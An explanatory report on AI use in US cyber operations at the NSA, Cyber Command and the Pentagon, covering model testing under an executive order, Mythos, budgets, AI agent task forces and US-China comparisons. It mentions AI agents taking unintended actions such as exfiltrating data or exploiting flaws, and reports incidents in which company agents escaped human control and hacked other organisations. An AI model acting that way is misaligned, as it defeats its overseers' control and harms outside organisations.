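# AI for cyber operations at the NSA, US Cyber Command and the Pentagon, and whether it keeps the United States ahead

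## The NSA's AI centre and its role in testing commercial models

Cyber operations involve entering, disrupting, defending and monitoring computer networks. Since 2023 the Department of Defense and two of its components, the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command, have created offices, plans and budgets to do more of this work with artificial intelligence (AI). The department is also known as the Pentagon, and the Trump administration calls it the Department of War. Officials present the effort as a way to keep the United States ahead of its rivals, above all China, as the strongest commercial AI models become able to find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. Much of the work is classified. Some of it appears in published orders, guidance and remarks by named officials, but a good deal is public only through news reports that cite anonymous sources, and those reports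 deserve more caution.

### Two organisations under one general

The NSA collects signals intelligence by intercepting foreign communications and taking information from foreign computers. It also designs the codes that protect American secrets and advises on the security of the government's most sensitive networks. Cyber Command, a military command newer than the NSA, defends the Pentagon's networks, carries out cyber attacks in support of other commanders and works against foreign hackers who threaten the country. Army Gen. Joshua Rudd has led both since March 2026, and they share resources and a campus at Fort Meade, Maryland.

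The NSA and Cyber Command share a single leader, an arrangement officials call the "dual hat". It dates from the command's opening in 2010, when the command had few tools or trained hackers of its own and borrowed the NSA's. A single leader can also settle disputes when spies and soldiers want different things from the same foreign network.

Those quarrels come from the way the work is done. A spy enters a network quietly, copies what is there and hopes the owner never notices. An attacker may get in the same way but then disables or destroys something, which tends to reveal the intrusion and end the spying. A defender looks for the same kinds of flaw to fix them. An AI model that is good at finding flaws can help with all of this, so readers can't tell from a report that an agency "uses" such a model what the agency uses it for.

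### A centre for securing AI

The NSA founded its AI Security Center to protect AI systems, and its stated purpose did not include hacking with AI. Gen. Paul Nakasone, who then led both the NSA and Cyber Command, announced the centre at the National Press Club in Washington on 28 September 2023. Defense One's *NSA to stand up AI security center* reported that a recent NSA study had found that the agency must pay more attention to securing AI. Defence companies and the owners of national security systems were buying AI and building it into their equipment, and Nakasone expected adversaries to start looking for weaknesses in it. The centre became part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the NSA's office for working with private companies, and took over the AI security work that had been scattered across the agency.

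Nakasone defined that work as "protecting AI systems from learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". Roughly, a system learns the wrong thing when someone tampers with its training data, does the wrong thing when someone tricks it into a harmful action, and reveals the wrong thing when it leaks secrets. His fuller definition, quoted by Breaking Defense, also covered the theft of AI systems. According to *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023), the Pentagon's own account of the speech, Nakasone said the United States led in AI but should not take the lead for granted, because adversaries with a long history of stealing American intellectual property would try to "co-opt our advances in AI and corrupt our application of it". On this reasoning, the centre helps the country stay ahead by making its AI harder to steal or corrupt.

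Most of the centre's public work is guidance. In April 2024 it published the first document it had led, on deploying AI systems securely, with partner agencies including those of Britain and New Zealand. The NSA wrote it for national security users but considered it useful to anyone bringing AI into a managed network. In May 2025 the NSA (2025) released the centre's advice on securing the data used to train and run AI. The NSA's *Artificial Intelligence* news page also lists joint guidance from December 2025 on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

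In a release of 20 October 2026, the centre, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, set out ten practices for handling "control incidents" while developers train and test AI. The NSA (2026) defines these incidents as cases in which AI agents take significant real-world actions that their user did not intend, such as moving sensitive data out of a system or exploiting a flaw to gain unauthorised access. The practices address danger from AI systems themselves, whereas Nakasone had spoken mainly of foreign attackers in 2023.

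In that release the centre has a new name, the Super Intelligence Security Center. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump had signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in government, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order applied to all executive departments and agencies, but Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some were still writing "AI" in December. The order is probably the reason for the centre's new name, but the timing is uncertain because one copy of the centre's NSA web page with the new name has an index date of 19 August, about six weeks before the order. The aims on that page are much the same as in 2023: to find and counter weaknesses in the nation's AI, to work with industry and experts, and to promote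 good security practice.

The centre's place in the agency may be changing too. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, cites anonymous sources on a plan that Rudd gave NSA staff in early September. The plan would replace the existing directorates with centres for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence, which are to be fully operational by January 2027. The sources expected Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's elite hacking group, to go under global intelligence. They did not know what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, or how the plan would change the NSA's relations with Cyber Command. In October the NSA's website still listed the AI Security Center, under its new name, as part of the Collaboration Center.

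### The executive order of June 2026

The NSA took on a role in testing commercial models because some had become good at hacking. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a frontier model (one of the most capable general models of its time), but withheld it from public release, citing the model's skill at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Anthropic said Mythos could do this in every major operating system and web browser. OpenAI and other developers followed with models of similar ability, and the government had to decide how early it wanted to see the next ones.

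Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. An earlier draft would have asked developers for 90 days' access to their models before release. The White House dropped that draft after companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

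The process starts with a classified benchmark that measures how well an AI model can hack. Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to develop it and set a threshold. The NSA director decides which models meet the threshold and become "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Officials may share their assessments with developers, but outsiders cannot check what the threshold is or whether it is a good one.

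A company that joins the voluntary framework can ask the government, while a model is still in development, whether it is likely to count as covered. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The company can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure. The public release may come well after this limited one. Nothing in the section may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

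The order does not mention open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The White House told major developers in August that the testing programme would exclude them, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. This is a large exception because nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it, whereas the owner of a closed model can restrict or change it after release. A test before release is therefore the last point at which a warning could keep an open-weight model from people who would misuse it.

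The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a neutral briefing for members of Congress, pointed to other gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order did not define a covered frontier model or provide new money. The briefing also warned that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models would be an attractive target for spies.

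Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, a companion directive on the government's own use of AI. In it he told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. He also told the NSA director to work through the AI Security Center to help industry secure its data centres and AI technology. The executive order, by contrast, gives the power over covered models to the director and does not mention the centre.

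### Models that the government reportedly held back

The NSA may have more influence over releases than the order suggests. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. VandeHei wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and that the arrangement was in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime", but broadly approved of it. For the claim about rejected models, the Axios article names no models or companies, gives no dates and does not describe its sources. It also does not explain whether "rejected" means that officials forbade a release, talked a company out of one, or declined a model for their own use.

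The Congressional Research Service gives the claim some support. In July it had listed, among the administration's "other approaches", a requirement that Anthropic suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking ability. So the government has blocked at least one model. The order's bar on mandatory licensing does not rule this out, because as worded it limits only what officials may do under that section and leaves in place their powers under other laws, such as export controls. A developer who knows this may find the voluntary framework hard to refuse. Still, one documented case does not establish a hidden system of approvals, and VandeHei's report is the only source for "several models".

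### What the NSA does with AI itself

In August 2026, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in Bethesda, Maryland, "We want access to all the models," and added that the agency would make full use of that access. Kosiba said the NSA had used AI in various forms for decades, but what the new models could do had changed, and people would always have to "double-, triple-check" that their use complied with the law. He did not name the companies in talks with the agency or the models it was using, or say whether any developer had yet handed over an unreleased system. Defense One pointed out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving one for security tests.

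Analysis is one use of AI that officials discuss on the record. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, reported in September that the NSA collects far more data than its analysts can read, and that its cybersecurity chief expects AI to do tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster". This forecast was not based on measured results. Earlier, in May, the NSA and Cyber Command formed a joint task force to bring commercial models onto highly classified networks.

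Information about the NSA's use of Mythos comes from anonymous sources. In April, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* cited two sources who said the agency was using the model. Anthropic had by then given about 40 organisations access but named only 12, and one source said the NSA was among the others. It was unclear how the NSA was using Mythos, though other organisations with access mostly scanned their own systems for flaws. Anthropic declined to comment and the NSA did not respond.

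In June the Financial Times went further, reporting that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations, as summarised in Paganini (2026), *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*. Two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only adapted the model and set it up. Some retellings were less cautious. The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* goes further than the article, which says only that Mythos "could" be used for the break-ins. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the agency reportedly tried Mythos on its own systems first, then looked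 for flaws in Microsoft's, and only later began to explore offensive uses, which fits a cautious reading.

In August, current and former officials told The New York Times that the NSA's use of Mythos was experimental. They said the agency was using it to test the defences of US military networks and evaluating how well it could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Finding a weakness is a step towards entering a foreign network, but the officials did not describe the NSA using Mythos to enter one.

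The NSA has very likely used Mythos, since three news organisations have separately reported it. The agency has likely also explored using it for offence, though the evidence for that is weaker. None of these reports establishes that the NSA has used it to break into a foreign network.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The NSA was using Mythos while its parent department, the Pentagon, was trying to end its dealings with Anthropic, the company that made the model. In contract talks in early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic make Claude, its general-purpose model, available for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or the development of autonomous weapons. In February the department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and moved to stop doing business with it and to make defence suppliers do the same. Some defence officials took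 Anthropic's stance as proof that the military could not count on it in a crisis, which the company denied. Anthropic sued, and by August a federal judge had temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The NSA had meanwhile obtained exceptions that let it keep working with the company.

The NSA's access failed for a different reason. Some time before late August, parts of the agency lost the use of Mythos 5, a later version, during a dispute between Anthropic and the administration over export controls, the rules on which technology may leave the country. This is probably the suspension that the Congressional Research Service mentioned in July. The administration later lifted the restrictions. Trump's June memorandum offers no protection against such an interruption, because it came from the government's own policy. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* explained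 that the memorandum forbids companies to disable or alter, without the government's approval, an AI system that American forces depend on. Both episodes are relevant to the risk of depending on private companies for such tools.

### The encryption findings of December 2026

By the end of 2026 the NSA's dealings with AI companies had extended to codes, the agency's oldest business. On 2 December the NSA disclosed, in a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The three offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but urged industry to upgrade quickly to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

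Anthropic and OpenAI followed on 5 December with a statement that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat and did not affect the post-quantum standards. They did not name the algorithms. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the government since the summer of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics involved. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

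The New York Times reported on 3 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to stay with a small team in close contact with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, noted that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request. VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, and gave one motive, which was that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the research and use it to break encryption.

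Accounts differ on how firm the request was. The New York Times and VandeHei wrote that officials "asked" the companies to stop. Wheatley (2026) used "told" in the headline, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, and reported that the agency was considering tighter restrictions. Executive Order 14409 gives no power to order such a halt, because its framework is voluntary and covers access to models, not what companies may research. The companies announced no pause in their statement of 5 December, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of them had stopped.

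## Cyber Command's AI roadmap, task forces and budget

Outsiders can follow Cyber Command's AI programme more easily than the NSA's, because Congress ordered the plan behind it and the command must request funding every year. Congress used the fiscal 2023 defence policy law to tell the command and the Pentagon's chief information officer to write a five-year plan for quickly adopting AI in the military's cyber forces. The plan had to cover the AI systems and the data they need. According to DefenseScoop's *Cybercom establishes AI task force*, the command and the chief information officer had to coordinate with the NSA director and three Pentagon officials, including the head of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious early-stage research.

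### The roadmap and the 2024 AI task force

Cyber Command had written its AI roadmap by April 2024. Michael Clark, its deputy director of plans and policy, presented it that September at a conference run by the software company C3 AI. The roadmap contains more than 100 activities, according to U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM Unveils AI Roadmap for Cyber Operations* (2024), in areas that include security, national defence and "contested logistics", the work of supplying forces while an enemy tries to stop it. The command planned to start with more than 60 pilot projects and 26 new initiatives. It did not name them in the announcement, so outsiders cannot check how many have succeeded. The obstacles it listed include hiring, computing infrastructure and policy limits.

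Gen. Timothy Haugh, who then led both Cyber Command and the NSA, announced the AI task force in April 2024 to put the roadmap into practice. Haugh said the cyber forces had used AI for years, and that the new unit would "move us from opportunistic AI application to systematic adoption". He gave it three aims: to deliver AI tools to the offensive and defensive teams that the military services supply to the command, to work on the policies and standards the command needs before it can adopt AI widely, and to counter AI threats. The third aim could cover both hackers who use AI and attacks on the command's own AI systems.

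Haugh put the unit inside the Cyber National Mission Force, which defends the country against foreign hackers, rather than in a headquarters office. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Cybercom Task Force is Working to Mitigate Future AI Threats*, he said the force's commander could call on its experts "when she's got a hard problem". He also said the NSA had more than 170 generative AI projects, many mainly to let staff learn. Project counts, whether the NSA's 170 or Cyber Command's 60, are therefore a poor measure of what either organisation can do with AI.

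### Ninety-day trials and their reported results

The task force works in 90-day cycles. In each cycle it tests a commercial or government-built tool on an operational problem and judges whether the tool deserves wider use. Perez, a reporter at the government technology publication MeriTalk, described the method from the command's fiscal 2026 budget documents. The short cycles are meant to show a tool's limits, and how hard it is to fit into existing systems, before the command commits to it.

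The command chose five subjects for these trials:

- vulnerabilities and exploits, meaning software flaws and ways to use them
- network security, monitoring and visualisation
- modelling and predictive analytics
- persona and identity, which probably concerns who is behind an online account
- infrastructure and transport, probably the servers and connections that carry an operation

Cyber Command also planned to write data standards and label its operational data so that AI tools could use it. A model will have trouble detecting an intruder across several networks if each unit records the same event differently.

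In 2025 Morgan Adamski, the command's executive director, said generative AI had greatly cut the time needed to analyse network traffic for malicious activity, according to Digital Watch's *US Cyber Command integrates generative AI for enhanced cybersecurity operations*. Another tool came from Constellation, a joint project with DARPA that moves new technology into use. The command placed the tool at points on the Pentagon's network where it expected known enemy tactics to appear, and Adamski said it had found "previously unseen malicious activity". She also praised Panoptic Junction, an Army pilot that uses AI to check network traffic for anomalies and breaches of security rules. Its results led the command to consider using it across the whole network, which serves more than three million people.

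These are an official's claims about her own organisation's programme, and the published remarks include no figures for hours saved, intrusions found or false alarms. All the examples are defensive. The command has said much less about results from offensive operations, which is unsurprising because describing a successful break-in could help the victim fix the weakness.

### The chief AI officers and the newer task forces

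Cyber Command created the post of chief AI officer in 2025 to lead its part of the Pentagon's push to adopt AI. Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny took the job that November and held it for about ten months. *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026) reported in September that Ronzelle Green, a Coast Guard Reserve rear admiral, had replaced him. Green had most recently run research and development at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps. When he took over, people inside the command were complaining that its AI pilot projects were scattered.

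The joint task force that the NSA and Cyber Command formed in May 2026 is a separate body with the narrower job of working out how to run commercial models safely on "high-side" systems, the networks with the highest classification. These networks are kept apart from the public internet, so staff need versions of the models that work inside them. Rudd announced the group in an internal email. A Cyber Command officer leads it, and the NSA's AI Security Center provides most of the technical expertise. These details come from three anonymous sources who spoke to Politico. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* summarised Politico's report. According to that report, the arrival of models such as Mythos prompted the group's creation.

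Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. The task force began with nearly a dozen soldiers and civilians under a colonel. Its first agents did a few narrow jobs, such as data engineering. By October it had "mapped out" a whole cyber protection team of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Human cyber protection teams look for intruders on military networks and help to keep them out.

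Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said staff build an AI agent for one role, train it and let it practise in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. People check its work and retrain it, and over time they let it operate on the Army's part of the Pentagon's network. Some agents have therefore worked on a live network, but Eubank called them "basic" and did not describe a complete AI team defending a network by itself. The Army is also buying defensive agents from industry through Project Griffin, which a different unit, Task Force Secure, will run. Proposals from more than 100 companies had been narrowed to two by October.

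### Human oversight and the choice of models

Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* reported in the spring of 2026 that the command was testing different levels of human oversight but had ruled out full autonomy. "We would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool," Novotny said. He said existing military rules cover the risk of an AI system hitting civilian targets and that the command did not need new ones for AI. If the command trained a model to hack an entire country, he said, it would know about the hospitals and schools beforehand and would test whether the model followed instructions.

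Novotny did not say what kind of human oversight the command requires. A person "in the loop" might approve every step, approve a plan that the software then carries out, or watch and step in when something goes wrong. These give very different protection when software acts in seconds. Testing also has limits, because a foreign network may contain connections that nobody knew about when the model was trained. Novotny accepted that military work carries risk, and told a conference panel that at some scale the purpose of the military is "to be less secure and a little bit more dangerous".

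Army operators check an agent's work before the agent and its human partner move on to the next task. Eubank said that none of the agents had strayed so far, and that the command would "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time" as they learned. He compared this to how an organisation treats a new recruit. But good behaviour on simple tasks is weaker evidence about an agent than about a person, since a small change in its instructions or surroundings can make an AI system act quite differently. The Army is expanding this work after incidents in which agents from leading AI companies escaped human control and hacked other organisations.

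Novotny wanted to avoid depending on any one supplier. Cyber Command is building its systems so that operators can replace one model with another, whoever made it. He said they could even use "an open-source made-in-China model" if they wanted one, and that he was "zero percent concerned about politics". At the time, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was complicating the government's access to the company's newest models, while OpenAI was offering agencies a competing model for cyber work.

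Being able to switch models protects the command if a supplier withdraws or the government bans one. It helps less if only one company has a model that can do the job, or if the alternative has not been cleared for the same classified network. Each new model also needs its own tests, because two models with similar scores can fail in different ways. The command could run a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers without sending anything to China, but it would still have to check for any harmful behaviour trained into it.

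### How much money the command has asked for

Cyber Command first asked for money specifically for AI in fiscal 2026, the budget year that began in October 2025. It requested $5 million for a project called "AI for Cyber Operations". As Perez reported, the command moved this sum from its operations and maintenance budget into research and development, so at least part of what looked like a new programme was existing money under a new heading. The next request was far larger. Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* gave these figures:

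| Fiscal year | Millions of dollars | Status |
|---|---:|---|
| 2026 | 5 | Requested |
| 2027 | 138 | Requested |
| 2028 | 124 | Planned |
| 2029 | 50 | Planned |
| 2030 | 47 | Planned |

The increase from $5 million to $138 million is 26.6 times the original sum, which gives the 2,660 percent in the headline. The percentage is so large mainly because the original sum was small. The project would cost $359 million from 2027 to 2030, with 73 percent of that in the first two years. The command may expect to build the systems first and then pay to run them from other budgets, but Breaking Defense reported no official explanation for the drop in later years. Planned figures for those years are also not binding, and the Pentagon revises them with each new budget.

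The AI project accounts for about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's request for cyberspace activities in fiscal 2027. The full request is nearly $20.5 billion, up from about $15.1 billion the year before, according to MeriTalk. Of that, $12.1 billion is for cybersecurity and related work such as protecting weapons systems and modernising encryption. Another $7.7 billion is for cyberspace operations, of which Cyber Command would get $4.1 billion. At a hearing, Representative Pat Fallon, a Texas Republican, asked whether the command's request was large enough for the threats it faces. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, replied that the plan was to deepen the skills of its staff, not simply to add people.

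Cyber Command also spends money on AI outside the $138 million, so its total AI spending can't be calculated from the one budget line with "AI" in its name. In the fiscal 2026 budget, the AI project was part of a larger programme, Cyber Operations Technology Support, for which the command requested $903 million. HigherGov's *Cyber Operations Technology Support*, a summary of that programme, shows that its data and analytics project was also paying for AI pilots. Other projects in the programme develop cyber weapons, and some of that work involves automation.

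The AI project's figures exclude NSA and other classified spending. The $20.5 billion total includes some NSA money for cyberspace operations, but not the agency's classified intelligence budget. If the NSA spends heavily on AI for hacking, these figures would not show it.

### What the 2027 request would pay for

Cyber Command argued in its 2027 budget book, which justifies its request to Congress, that adversaries, "particularly China", were investing heavily in AI and putting American infrastructure at risk. It wanted tools that could find and counter intruders "at machine speed". Matishak and Breaking Defense both quoted the book and gave the same figures for 2026 and 2027. The figures for later years come from Breaking Defense. The book divides the work into four areas.

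In intelligence and reconnaissance, AI would help staff find, access and store important data and track what adversaries are doing. Attackers need this to learn how a foreign network is laid out, and defenders need it to recognise the habits of a group that may already be inside an American network.

For offensive operations, the command wants AI to help choose targets, plan missions and work out what each mission depends on. It aims to "increase operational throughput", or run more operations with the people it has, and to give commanders more options. Most of this is preparation, and the passages that Breaking Defense quoted do not describe AI launching an attack by itself, although the command also plans to use AI agents more generally.

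The defensive funding would speed up the analysis of malicious software, including samples from "hunt forward" operations, in which American teams search foreign partners' networks for intruders at the partners' invitation. It would also automate some use of intelligence and make reports more uniform, so that one team can act sooner on what another has found.

The remaining area covers shared foundations: training models, checking that AI systems work as intended, improving command and control, and teaching staff. One technique on the list is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up relevant documents before it answers. This lets an analyst ask about recent intelligence that was not in the model's training data.

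The command also plans to set up teams modelled on the 2024 AI task force throughout its organisation, and to offer large language models at several classification levels. It promised "measurable" improvements in all four areas, but Breaking Defense quoted no targets. Without targets, Congress would find it hard to tell in 2028 whether the $138 million had produced those improvements.

### What Congress has approved

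Congress had not approved the $138 million by mid-November 2026. MeriTalk reported that the House Appropriations Committee passed its version of the fiscal 2027 defence spending bill by 34 votes to 27 in June and sent it to the full House. On 15 November, six weeks into the fiscal year, the Senate's version was still a committee draft (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). When Congress is late, it usually passes a stopgap that holds spending near the previous year's level and restricts new projects. This would disrupt a project meant to grow from $5 million to $138 million more than one with a steady budget.

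Congress also writes a separate defence policy bill each year, which authorises programmes but does not fund them. The Senate's version, published in June as Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), authorises the full $31.7 million requested for "CYBERCOM Activities". The AI project was in a different budget line in fiscal 2026, so this figure does not show that senators endorsed the increase.

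However, the budget reconciliation law that President Trump signed in July 2025 had already provided $250 million for "the expansion of Cyber Command artificial intelligence lines of effort", according to the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory. Defense One's *Pentagon gets millions for cyber in GOP reconciliation act* (2025) reported the same amount. This one-time grant, made outside the annual budget, is 50 times the $5 million request for fiscal 2026 and nearly twice the request for 2027. Counting the grant, the large increase in the command's AI funding came in 2025, so the 2,660 percent rise between the two requests gives a misleading picture of its growth.

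The command may not have spent much of that money yet. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* complains that the Pentagon was slow to use its money from the 2025 law. Almost a year after Congress passed the law, the department had committed only half of the money to contracts and other obligations. That figure covers the whole department, and Cyber Command may have moved faster or slower.

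## Three views on whether these efforts keep the United States ahead

Officials defend these offices and budgets as a way to keep the United States ahead of its rivals in cyberspace, but analysts and allied governments disagree about whether it is ahead. Some believe the country leads and can preserve its lead by adopting AI quickly. Others think the lead is only months long, and still others think China has already caught up or moved ahead. Some compare AI models, while others compare cyber power as a whole, which also includes trained hackers, hidden access to foreign networks and the strength of defences at home.

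### The official case for an American lead

Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 28 April that in a world changed by AI, advantage "accrues to the side that sustains speed and efficiency" in gathering data, building models, and deploying and updating them at scale. That side must also keep adversaries from exploiting its own systems and data. On this reasoning, even the best model gives little advantage to a military that takes a year to install it, which would explain Cyber Command's 90-day trials and its hurry to get commercial models onto classified networks.

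Sutton (2026) had made a similar case to the House Armed Services Committee a week earlier, in *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*. She called this a decisive era in which "first movers who rapidly adopt AI" would gain advantages over "fast followers". She said AI would take over lower-risk work and free the military's hackers for more specialised tasks. She added that hackers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were already using AI, and cited Google's finding that attackers used its Gemini model at every stage of an operation. Her example also points to a limit of the first-mover argument, since an adversary can sometimes use an American model.

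Both officials were vaguer about whether the United States leads now. Rudd wanted the command to buy technology fast enough "to keep the United States ahead of our adversaries in the cyber domain", which implies a lead but not its size. Sutton spoke of maintaining "the world's most elite cyber force", but one of her three priorities was to "gain" strategic advantage in cyberspace. In her remark about first movers, she did not say whether the United States is one. Both were referring to a lead in cyber forces generally, with AI as a means of keeping it.

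Rudd also admitted that his teams, though they met readiness standards, were "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment", and Sutton said the Pentagon's way of building cyber talent had not kept pace. Their remedy is CYBERCOM 2.0, an overhaul of how the military recruits, trains and keeps its hackers. Rudd said it would let the United States "overmatch quantity with quality", which suggests he does not expect to match China's numbers.

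The White House made the boldest claim. In its 2026 cyber strategy, it credits the country with "capabilities that the rest of the world can only begin to imagine", as quoted by Ferren in *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China*. The claim covers all American cyber capabilities, and outsiders can't check it because the most important ones are secret. The strategy has about four pages of substance, in which the White House calls for rapid adoption of AI agents to defend and disrupt networks and does not mention China.

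Some analysts outside government agree that the country leads. In *Assessing US Cyber Power* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), independent researcher Joshua Spooner expressed "high confidence" in America's "world-leading" cyber intelligence and offensive capabilities. He cited the NSA's worldwide signals intelligence, its skill at analysing malware and exploiting networks, its close ties with Cyber Command, and the country's strong private security industry. He did not compare these strengths with China's, so his article is better evidence that the United States is very capable than that it is ahead. He said little about AI, and thought that better coordination between agencies might matter as much as new technology. Iasiello also assumed a current lead in *Competing with China in Cyberspace*, where he called for more investment to keep Beijing "in its rearview".

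The strongest argument that these efforts keep the United States ahead is that the NSA could combine its intelligence reach with the American AI industry's models. The agency already knows foreign networks well. If it also gets the strongest models before its rivals do, it could find flaws sooner, fix those in its own systems and exploit some of the others. That would be an advantage in AI for cyber operations specifically. It depends on getting the models early and using them quickly, and the disputes with Anthropic show that neither is certain.

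### A lead of about seven months

In spring 2026, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wrote in the Financial Times that the best Chinese AI models trailed the leading American ones by about seven months, perhaps slightly more. In the article, *China's own Mythos is coming*, he called AI the decisive tool in cyberspace for both attack and defence.

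He said Mythos could chain several flaws together, and exploit or patch them, better than almost any human researcher. He argued that an adversary with a superior model could overwhelm American defences with flaws nobody knew about, but that defenders who got such a model first could find and fix those flaws before anyone attacked. He expected China to have a model as capable as Mythos soon, so he thought the country should use the seven months to strengthen its "entire digital infrastructure".

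McGuire did not think the gap was fixed, because Chinese developers relied on American and allied technology in several ways:

- They trained their models on American chips, which were better than Chinese ones and available in far greater numbers.
- They used the output of American models as training data, a practice called distillation, which helped them copy American capabilities.
- Chinese chipmakers needed advanced machines from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. In 2024 China bought more deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, from the Dutch company ASML than all other countries combined.

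Without this help, he argued, Chinese models would trail by years. He wanted Washington to stop all exports of AI chips to China, act against smuggling, and block Chinese companies from renting restricted chips through cloud services or using American models. He also wanted a ban on selling China the equipment to make advanced chips. These steps could extend the lead to 18 months or more. He saw no conflict between them and talks on AI safety, and recalled that the United States had kept its technology from the Soviet nuclear programme but eventually shared locks that prevented unauthorised launches.

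If McGuire is right, export controls do more to preserve the lead than anything in Cyber Command's budget, and the agencies' main task is to use the time well. That is hard because, although a model may find a flaw in hours, a hospital or water company still has to test the fix, install it and perhaps take equipment out of service. Counted from the announcement of Mythos in April, the seven months ended in November 2026. McGuire called the work "a continuous effort, not a one-time push", since each new model can find flaws that the last one missed.

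He did not explain how he arrived at seven months. The gap in hacking ability may also differ from the gap between general models, and we cannot learn much from either about hackers who already get in by older methods.

### The case that China is a peer

Nikita Shah of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the United States does not have a comfortable lead. In *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*, she judges China by its sophistication, scale, stealth and strategy. These criteria cover cyber power as a whole, and AI comes up mainly under sophistication.

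Her case for sophistication rests mostly on what Chinese hackers have already done. They have broken into American energy, transport and water systems, the Treasury, and the systems police use for wiretaps. She writes that two years after the Salt Typhoon group's intrusion into telephone networks came to light, the United States still could not be confident that it had removed the hackers.

Shah describes the scale of China's talent pool, which runs from hacking competitions and universities to the intelligence services and the military, and reaches into the hundreds of thousands. Private companies hunt for zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, and Chinese law requires companies to pass the flaws they find to the state. As a result, the government has a steady supply of ways into foreign systems and can rebuild its operations faster than the United States can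 disrupt them.

Chinese operators achieve stealth partly by attacking routers and firewalls, and partly by using legitimate tools already on a victim's system, which makes them look like ordinary administrators. They also send their traffic through large covert networks of other people's devices. None of this is unique to China, but thousands of people doing it at once make the operations much harder to detect and trace. On strategy, Shah argues that Beijing has stated its aim of becoming a cyber superpower and organised companies, universities and laws around it, while American intentions remain ambiguous. She also warns against portraying China as invincible.

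Shah's case is weakest on AI. She mentions "suggestions" that China may have built a more scalable and autonomous equivalent of Mythos some years ago, but she does not name the system, say who made the suggestions or describe any evidence for them. Yet she says this implies that Chinese tools for finding flaws are years ahead of American ones. If true, that would be among the most important facts in the dispute, and it needs far better support. She also infers that the Salt Typhoon hackers probably used large language models, because they picked out specific people, including Donald Trump and JD Vance, from a mass of stolen data. But someone who knows a target's phone number can search call records for it without a language model.

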